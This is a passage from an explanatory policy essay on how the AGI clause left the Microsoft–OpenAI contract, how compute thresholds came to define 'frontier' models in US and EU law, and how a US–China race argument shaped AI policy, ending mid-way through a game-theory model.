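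The companies' announcement did not name the panel's members or give any criteria. The panel could verify AGI only after OpenAI declared it, so OpenAI could still delay verification indefinitely by not making a declaration. The Decoder pointed out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" two months before the deal.

### The end of the clause

AGI may also be a condition in a second large OpenAI contract, with Amazon. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, starting with $15 billion. Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report, made during the negotiations, that the other $35 billion might depend on a stock-market listing or an AGI milestone. According to GeekWire, the filings show that Amazon must pay if OpenAI goes public or if another event occurs, which the companies redacted. Altman said,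 "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached", which GeekWire took as a sign that the redacted milestone was not AGI. But his remark doesn't rule out a payment triggered by AGI. If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI stood to gain $35 billion by reaching it before the commitment expired at the end of 2028.

On the day of the Amazon announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their own definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They did not disclose the definition.

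Two months later, on April 27, the two companies rewrote the terms. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but gave up exclusivity, and OpenAI could sell its products through any cloud provider. The announcement does not contain the word AGI. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both concluded from the quoted phrase that the AGI clause was gone. Under the new terms nobody had to declare AGI, and the date of a declaration would not affect payments to either company. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) describes both companies as wanting clearer finances and the freedom to make deals with others.

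On September 3, 2026, 129 days after the change, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman, by then its president, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer had a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel with a fifth of OpenAI's revenue at stake. The timing is consistent with the contract having made OpenAI's executives careful with the word. But Brockman also considered Astra a "generational leap", and a better model could explain his remark just as well.

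OpenAI's legal mission still refers to AGI. Fortune (2026) counted six changes to the mission statement over nine annual tax filings, the last of which removed every reference to safety. The remaining sentence, quoted in Willison's *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (2026), commits OpenAI to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still controls the company and has the same mission. Altman's principles of April 2026 put less weight on AGI (heise online, *OpenAI redefines its mission*, 2026), but the Charter still contains the 2018 definition. Tech Trenches checked the launch materials for Astra against that definition and found no demonstration that the model outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

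## How "frontier" became a legal category, 2023–2025

OpenAI and Microsoft could drop AGI from their contract when the term became a nuisance. Legislators who wanted rules for the most powerful AI systems also had trouble defining AGI, and from 2023 they used "frontier" instead. A law about "frontier" models, the most capable of their time, can apply without anyone deciding whether a machine is generally intelligent. But a company needs to know before it pays to train a model whether the law will cover it, so lawmakers defined "frontier" by the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

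### The letters and hearings of 2023

The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter in March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Elon Musk, who had incorporated xAI earlier that month. They wanted to pause only the development of ever larger models, and they wanted governments to track large pools of computing power.

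The letter used a named product, GPT-4, as its limit, which made the limit easy to understand but hard to apply. OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, so another laboratory could not have known whether its next model would exceed the limit.

On 16 May Sam Altman proposed to a subcommittee of the US Senate that an agency license any AI project above a certain scale of capability, with the power to revoke licences. When senators asked where the threshold should be, he said the easiest measure was the computing power used in training, though the figure would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do, such as helping someone make a new biological agent, but thought this would be harder to define. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses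 of AI instead of the technology itself. Legislators spent the next two years arguing over whether to regulate computing power, dangerous abilities or uses.

Two weeks later Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not specify which AI systems it covered. In July Amodei told the same Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks.

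### A word with several meanings

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published that month, did the most to define the term. It used "frontier AI" for foundation models so advanced that they "could possess dangerous capabilities" that seriously threaten the public. A foundation model is one that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Researchers already used the phrase, but the paper tied it to a plan for regulation that included safety standards, registration and possibly licences.

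Nine of the paper's 24 authors had ties to companies that built such models: five to OpenAI (one as a contractor), two to Google DeepMind, one to Microsoft and one to Cohere's research arm. The others came mostly from universities and think tanks. The paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with all of it, and it lists regulatory capture among the dangers of its proposal.

The case for a special category was that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that its developer cannot reliably prevent misuse once many people are using it, and that nobody can recall it once others have copied it. Regulators would therefore have to act before release, and sometimes before training, when no one can yet test what the model will do. This is why the definition includes the word "could". Anderljung and colleagues did not think any 2023 model was dangerous enough to qualify,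 but they considered it prudent to assume that the next generation might be.

Some of the authors instead wanted to define frontier development by novelty, as any development aimed at new and broad capabilities. Industry chose a similar definition. On 26 July, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023) describes as an industry body for "safe and responsible development". Confino (2023), in *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, called it possibly "the first true A.I. lobby".

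According to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023), the companies behind the forum used "frontier" for models still in development that would exceed the abilities of existing ones. This definition would include a harmless model that outperformed all existing ones, whereas Anderljung and colleagues' definition would exclude that model but include a two-year-old model that could help design a pathogen. Futurum Group's analysts noted in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group* that "frontier models" was not yet a widely accepted term.

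The word "frontier" already had a long political history in the United States outside AI. In 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that the moving edge of settlement had formed the American character, three years after the census had declared that the edge no longer existed. In 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had directed the government's wartime research, used the image to ask for public money in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, a report to the president. He recalled that the government had once given land to pioneers and argued that although such frontiers had mostly disappeared, "the frontier of science remains". Congress created the National Science Foundation five years later. Economists use "frontier" for the most that anyone can produce with a given set of inputs, which is closer to what AI researchers mean.

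These associations are flattering, so a company can comfortably call itself a frontier lab even when a legislature uses the same word to decide whom to regulate. It would be unlikely to advertise itself as a "dangerous-capability lab". There is no sign that anyone chose "frontier" because it was flattering, and the economists' sense of the word is enough to explain the choice.

Governments adopted the word within months. In September 2023 Britain renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce, and in November it held an international summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre where I. J. Good had worked. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there, as did the European Union. They applied "frontier" to general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced of the day, and also to narrow systems that could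 cause harm, which Anderljung and colleagues had deliberately left out. The definition could be loose because the declaration was not binding.

### Counting operations

Anderljung and colleagues admitted that their definition was too vague for a binding rule. In an appendix, they suggested ways to make it precise, including covering any foundation model trained with more than a set amount of computation, "for example, 10^26 FLOP". A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication, and they estimated that 10^26 of them would cost around $100 million or more. More computation tends to produce more capable models. Developers also plan the amount in advance, so they can tell before training whether a rule will apply.

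President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the same number. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. The order called these models "dual-use foundation models", not "frontier" models. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the threshold was 10^23 operations. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster of that size would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, or about a month at a more realistic 40% of full speed.

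The European Union set a lower threshold in its AI Act, which became law in 2024. Under the Act, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below the threshold or change the threshold itself.

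The standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of words or word pieces in the training text. To predict the next piece of text, the model uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust that parameter afterwards takes about four more operations, which makes six.

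Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion word pieces. So

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU line and well under half of the American one. Meta would have reached the EU line after about 4.1 trillion word pieces and the American one after about 41 trillion. The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, the model in the open letter, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The EU line therefore covered models that people were already using, while the American line was set for models that did not yet exist.

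### California and New York

President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but by then state legislators had adopted its compute threshold. California state senator Scott Wiener did so first, in SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, hire an outside auditor every year, and keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm.

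The bill has "frontier" in its title but defines a "covered model" instead, as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If that many operations cost $100 million when the law took effect and the price of computing then halved, the same training run would cost $50 million and would no longer be covered. A developer could then use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the law applied. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the $100 million threshold, which was due to rise with inflation.

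Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he argued that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as large ones, so a law aimed at size could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. Both objections follow if size is a poor measure of risk. Widening the bill to cover smaller models could have met the first, but not the second, which was that the bill covered too much.

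California Compute's *SB 1047 Veto* answers the first complaint by arguing that no bill can anticipate every future risk, so it made sense to pass this one and expand it later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz attacked the second in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that if developers can build unsafe systems and the law restricts only how people use them, nobody can enforce the restrictions. His argument is strong for models that anyone can download and alter, but weaker for use in hospitals or banks, which regulators already inspect.

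Newsom asked a group of experts for an alternative, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, to carry out their recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls it much narrower than SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

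The governor had therefore accepted the same threshold he had objected to, but SB 53 changed what developers above it had to do. They must publish basic facts about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. SB 53 does not require developers to build in a shutdown or undergo an audit, and it does not ban the release of risky models.

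Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic supported the bill, while two business groups, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, opposed it. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary corporate commitments into something the public can enforce. The legislators wrote much the same into the law, noting that the major developers already published such commitments. For those firms, the main change was that they could now be penalized for breaking their own commitments.

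New York went through a similar process with a single law. In June 2025 its legislature passed the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (New York State Senate, 2025), or RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Like SB 1047, it set a threshold that combined 10^26 operations with a $100 million cost. It also covered distilled models, meaning smaller models trained on the output of a larger one, if their computing cost more than $5 million.

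Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December on condition that legislators change it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions almost word for word. It drops the ban on risky releases and the clause on distilled models, and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is stricter than California's.

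The replacement also changed who counts as a large developer. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the original test was based on computing and the new one is based on revenue. A start-up that has spent $150 million training a frontier model but has no revenue yet would have been a large developer under the first version. Under the second, it has only the lighter duties and does not face the penalties for failing to publish or report, however capable its model is.

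| Text | What brings a model or developer under it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption of systemic risk | Duties for new models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| SB 1047, California (2024) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Vetoed |
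| SB 53, California (2025) | More than 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York (2025, amended 2026) | The same tests as SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

*Compute thresholds in American and European rules*

Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that requires independent audits. Dunne thinks the three states coordinated on purpose (*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, 2026). All of these laws face federal opposition. An order that Trump signed in December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025).

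### Is computing power the right test?

A fixed computation threshold becomes outdated, as Altman had told the Senate it would. Anderljung and colleagues warned that better algorithms produce more capable models with the same number of operations. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.25 × 10^25 in three years, an eighth of the American threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggested a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as models improved on standard tests, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes such a formula.

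By the end of 2024, efficient models were already falling below the compute threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion word pieces. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each piece, so the same formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13), or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1, yet DeepSeek reported better results than Llama's on many tests. It is also only about a third of even the EU threshold. The Commission could still bring such a model under the EU's rules by designating it, but California and New York have no equivalent power.

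The laws also leave out the computation a trained model uses to work through a problem before answering. Whether a company lets a model work for a second or an hour makes no difference to whether it meets the threshold. SB 53 does count later rounds of training, including reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from a score. Otherwise a developer could avoid the threshold by stopping the first round just short of 10^26 operations and calling the rest something other than training.

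Other critics object to the choice of risks. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. A program that wrongly rejected a million job applicants would not qualify, and it would probably be far too small to count as a frontier model. Then vice-president Kamala Harris made this point in London during the Bletchley summit, when she asked whether losing a health plan because of a faulty algorithm was not existential for a pensioner.

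Even some catastrophic risks fall outside the category. Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers told a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The system was not frontier AI by their definition because it was not a foundation model, and they thought narrower laws would suit it better. Biden's order partly addressed this problem by setting a lower threshold for biological models, but that threshold ended when the order was revoked.

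The objection about ordinary harms is strongest if frontier laws take the place of other laws. That did not happen in California in 2024. In his veto message for SB 1047, Newsom wrote that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. The debate over SB 1047 took up much of legislators' limited time, but they still passed those other bills.

Supporters of a compute threshold mostly concede that it is crude, but defend it because the alternatives are harder to use. A threshold based on dangerous abilities requires tests that nobody can run until the model exists, and someone must then decide what counts as passing. A developer can calculate training compute from its own plans, and an inspector can check the figure against records of chips and electricity. A compute threshold also spares small firms and universities, few of which can spend $100 million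 on one training run. Falling compute prices will weaken that protection, but the revenue test in SB 53 and the RAISE Act restores some of it.

The threshold's crudeness matters more when the law demands more of models above it. If a harmless model crosses 10^26 operations under SB 53, its developer has to write reports. Under a licensing system like the one Altman proposed, the same mistake could stop a useful product. Missing a dangerous model is more serious under any of these laws, because a developer whose model falls below the threshold doesn't have to report anything. SB 53 acknowledges this in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

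AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) also treats SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws, and lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions California still has to get right. Newsom's administration now wants to go well beyond disclosure. Its November 2026 recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), include baseline standards for all AI companies, not only those at the frontier, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation* with 23 others, was one of the four experts who advised on the recommendations.

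SB 53's numerical threshold for a "frontier model" remains in place for now. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review the definition every year, with the first report due by 1 January 2027, but the department can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

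## The argument that there is a race with China, 2024–2026

Opponents of the state laws on frontier models argued, among other things, that the laws would help China. They relied on a broader claim that the United States and China are racing to build the most powerful AI and that the winner will dominate the other. Between 2024 and 2026, people used this claim to argue for public spending on AGI, for fewer rules, and both for and against selling American chips to China.

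### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

The best-known version comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. He made the case for racing in one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*. With the forecast from the rest of the series, it has three premises and a conclusion:

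1. AGI could arrive as soon as 2027, and superintelligence about a year after it.
2. Superintelligence will give the country that has it a decisive military advantage.
3. China will be a serious competitor once its leaders grasp what AGI could do.
4. So the United States must build faster and guard its secrets better.

Aschenbrenner put rough numbers on Bostrom's idea of a decisive advantage. By his estimate, the American-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. He expected superintelligent researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a one-year lead in AI would become a lead of more than ten years in weapons, and two or three years would be enough for a victory as one-sided as the Gulf War. He thought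 such a lead would be decisive even against a nuclear power, because better sensors could find its submarines, tiny drones could sabotage its launchers and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile.

In 2024 he rated China's models as comparable, at best, to those of second-tier American laboratories. He did not say that China was already racing, but wrote about what would happen "if and when" the Communist Party woke up to AGI. In his view, China could then make up for worse chips by spending more on them, and it had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total. It could also steal the American laboratories' algorithms, which he thought would be trivially easy because their security was poor.

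Aschenbrenner also saw a lead as the best way to make AI safe. He argued that a country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that it could control its systems, but that any pause would be too risky with a lead of only two months. He dismissed a treaty as unstable because either side could break it in secret and win outright. He would offer China a deal only once an American victory was certain. The United States would share the benefits of superintelligence and leave China alone if China accepted safety rules.

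He later started a hedge fund that, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, manages more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres. The fund gains if governments and companies take his advice, but someone who sincerely believed the forecast would probably invest in the same things.

### How soon, and how decisive?

In November 2025 Jon Lindsay, who studies international security at Georgia Tech, put the chance of AGI appearing in 2027, or even in 2041, at about zero. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, Lindsay (2025) defined AGI as a single system that exceeds people in every cognitive area, and he thought that judgement about goals and values would remain a human function. Ten months later OpenAI's president said he believed his company had reached AGI, but he used the term much more loosely. Progress since 2024 has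 been closer to Aschenbrenner's forecast than to Lindsay's. But the military argument depends on superintelligence, which no company has announced.

The Gulf War is a weaker comparison because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear power needs only a few surviving missiles to retaliate, so an attacker's new technology would have to work almost perfectly the first time. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countries could protect their forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome (reported in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) discusses whether AGI would change the nuclear balance and whether it would mainly put destructive weapons within reach of more people.

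A lead might also be short. A sceptical essay from the Lowy Institute points out that Chinese laboratories follow American ones closely, and that the United States could not keep the atomic bomb to itself. It was the only nuclear power for four years but did not use that time to disarm the Soviet Union. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if superintelligence gave a far greater advantage than the first atomic bombs did, and if a government were willing to use it.

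### Is China trying to get there first?

China's State Council said in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer looked for signs of a race to AGI in later policy documents and found few. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive AI strategy, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI through industry. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence" without choosing one. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

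Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence". A Chinese official might use it for software that helps many industries, and an American reader might think the official means an attempt to build superintelligence.

Chinese companies' goals are more ambitious than the government's plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu has raised only about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. The Chinese government also has not pooled the country's computing power for a national project. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, thinks AGI will need a body.

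Public plans are weak evidence about intentions, because a government that thought AGI would decide wars might keep quiet about it. Spending is harder to hide, so low spending is better evidence. However, American export controls have left Chinese laboratories with fewer advanced chips, so the laboratories may be spending less partly because they cannot buy what they want. The evidence counts against the claim that China is racing to AGI now, but it does not refute Aschenbrenner's third premise, a forecast of what China would do later.

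Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, goes further. He says the story of a US–China race for dominance "began as, and in significant regards remains to date, a fiction", in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025). His article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* argues that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American and are racing one another. Much of the research behind this view comes from a small group of people. Transformer's article is based largely on a paper that the article's writer and editor wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh and a fourth author, and Rendall and colleagues also cite that paper. Others can check the policy documents and spending figures for themselves.

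### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. Under the proposal, the government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies and give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. All twelve commissioners approved the report.

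The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities" in every cognitive field, and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only matched people would meet the first part of this definition but not the second. Congress could not have told from the definition whether it would be funding AGI or superintelligence, or when the project would be finished.

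The full report is almost 800 pages long but mentions AGI only where it recommends the race, and it contains no evidence that China had a similar project. One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, nevertheless told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI". Helberg also advised the chief executive of Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. According to Transformer, Sam Altman had made a similar claim to American intelligence officials in 2017. He told them that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China and that OpenAI could keep up only if the government gave it billions of dollars. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

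Critics compared the commission's proposal with the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American officials and politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. The comparison is fair in that both warnings lacked evidence. But the dispute over AGI is largely about what China's leaders intend, which is harder to establish than the number of missiles, which satellites could count. American officials in the 1950s were also wrong about who was ahead, while the commission mainly feared losing a lead.

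The original Manhattan Project also began with fear of a rival, Germany, which turned out to be far from having a bomb. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) therefore recommends that any government AGI project put significant effort into assessing China's actual progress, since Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past. Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) found a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China, when neither Congress nor the administration intended to regulate AI much.

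### Stargate, DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

At the White House on 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announced Stargate, a $500 billion project to build American data centres. OpenAI promised that the project would secure American leadership in AI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* treats Stargate as an example of infrastructure that its backers justify by the need to stay competitive. OpenAI had wanted far more computing power for its own purposes since at least 2019, so rivalry with China was at most one reason for the project. Also on 21 January, Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

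DeepSeek had released its R1 model the day before, within hours of Trump revoking Biden's executive order on AI. David Sacks, who led AI policy in the White House, said R1 showed that the race was very competitive and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Several analysts argued instead that the United States should respond by restricting China further, through measures such as export controls, rather than by speeding up its own work. Like DeepSeek's V3, R1 showed what a Chinese company could do with limited resources, but it revealed little about the Chinese state's plans.

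In July 2025 the administration published its AI Action Plan under the title "Winning the Race". The plan calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). It proposes to remove regulatory barriers, speed up permits for data centres, buy more AI for the government and discourage state regulation. According to Transformer, OpenAI had mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the plan and had used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules on training data, among other requests.

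However, the administration meant something different by winning. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, victory would mean that most of the world used American chips and software. Such a contest for market share has no finish line, and a country can come second without being at the winner's mercy. The word "race" therefore remained in use without Aschenbrenner's first two premises, which were his reasons for considering second place so dangerous.

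### The race as a reason to block state laws

Companies had used China as an argument against regulation before the argument involved AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that California's SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI".

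By 2025 the argument had spread to both parties. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Senate hearing that May at which the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China, the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China", and Altman asked for regulation "that does not slow us down". Later that month the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1, and Cantwell helped lead the opposition to it. Senators who wanted to beat China evidently did not think this required blocking state AI laws. Trump's order of December 2025 sought a similar result without Congress. Leading the Future, a political fund launched by Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $100 million to oppose policies that would "enable China to gain global AI superiority", among other aims.

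It is hard to see how a disclosure law such as California's SB 53 would affect the race with China. The United States would lose its lead only if the paperwork delayed American laboratories by longer than that lead. Opponents have a better point about the cost of complying with many different state laws, but one strict federal law would solve that problem just as well as a lenient one would. China also regulates its own companies and has required security assessments for many public chatbots since 2023.

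### The race as a reason to restrict chips, and to sell them

The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China in October 2022. Transformer attributes the policy partly to officials' belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Dario Amodei of Anthropic also argued for strict export controls. In 2024 he proposed that an alliance of democracies use its lead in AI to offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for cooperation, with the offer backed by "robust military superiority" (quoted in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*).

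The Trump administration partly reversed the policy. In the summer of 2025 it let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip to China, which angered national-security experts, according to Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025). In December it agreed to sales of the more powerful H200 under some conditions. Nvidia argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. In November 2026 the government tightened the rules again. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, companies now need a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms, some of which had been using Nvidia chips abroad.

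Both camps say they want to win the race, and both have money at stake. Nvidia loses sales under export controls, while Anthropic sells no chips and competes with Chinese laboratories. Which policy makes sense depends on what the race is for. Selling China chips that help it catch up would be reckless if a few months' lead in superintelligence would settle the balance of power, but may help if the contest is for customers. Rendall and colleagues interpret the repeated loosening of export controls as a sign that the American government has not consistently behaved as though it were in a race.

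### When is it rational to rush?

A simple game shows how much depends on beliefs. Two countries each choose whether to develop AI cautiously or to rush, without knowing what the other will choose. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one country's payoffs.

| | The other is cautious | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Be cautious** | 4 | 1 |
| **Rush** | 3 | 2 |

*One country's payoffs in a two-country example*

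A country scores 4 for caution and 3 for rushing if the other country is cautious, and 1 for caution and 2 for rushing if the other rushes. Mutual caution and mutual rushing are therefore both stable, because neither country gains by changing its choice alone. The better choice depends on how much a country trusts the other to be cautious. If it puts the probability of that at q, caution scores 4q + (1 − q) on average and rushing scores 3q + 2(1 − q), so caution is better when q is more than one half.

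If both countries come to believe in a winner-takes-all prize, the payoff for rushing alone rises from 3 to 6. Rushing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, because it yields 6 instead of 4 if the rival is cautious and 2 instead of 1 if the rival rushes. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries rush and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both were cautious.

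Both countries will rush even if only one believes in the prize. If only the United States does, it will rush whatever China does. China still values rushing alone at 3, but now it gets 1 for caution and 2 for rushing, so it rushes too. Talk of a race can have the same result when neither country believes in the prize. If Americans become convinced that China is probably racing, q falls below one half and rushing becomes the better choice at the original payoffs.

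*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, uses a fuller model and reaches a similar result. Countries are more likely to accelerate when they think the advantage of being first outweighs the risks, and cooperation is more stable when they think the risks are greater. In the model, one country is certain to build AGI, so caution means developing it more slowly rather than abandoning it.

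*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, works out how large the risk has to be. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm if the winner loses control of its AI, and p the probability that this happens. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets zero. A country that breaks a mutual pause can then expect

(1 − p) × W − p × D

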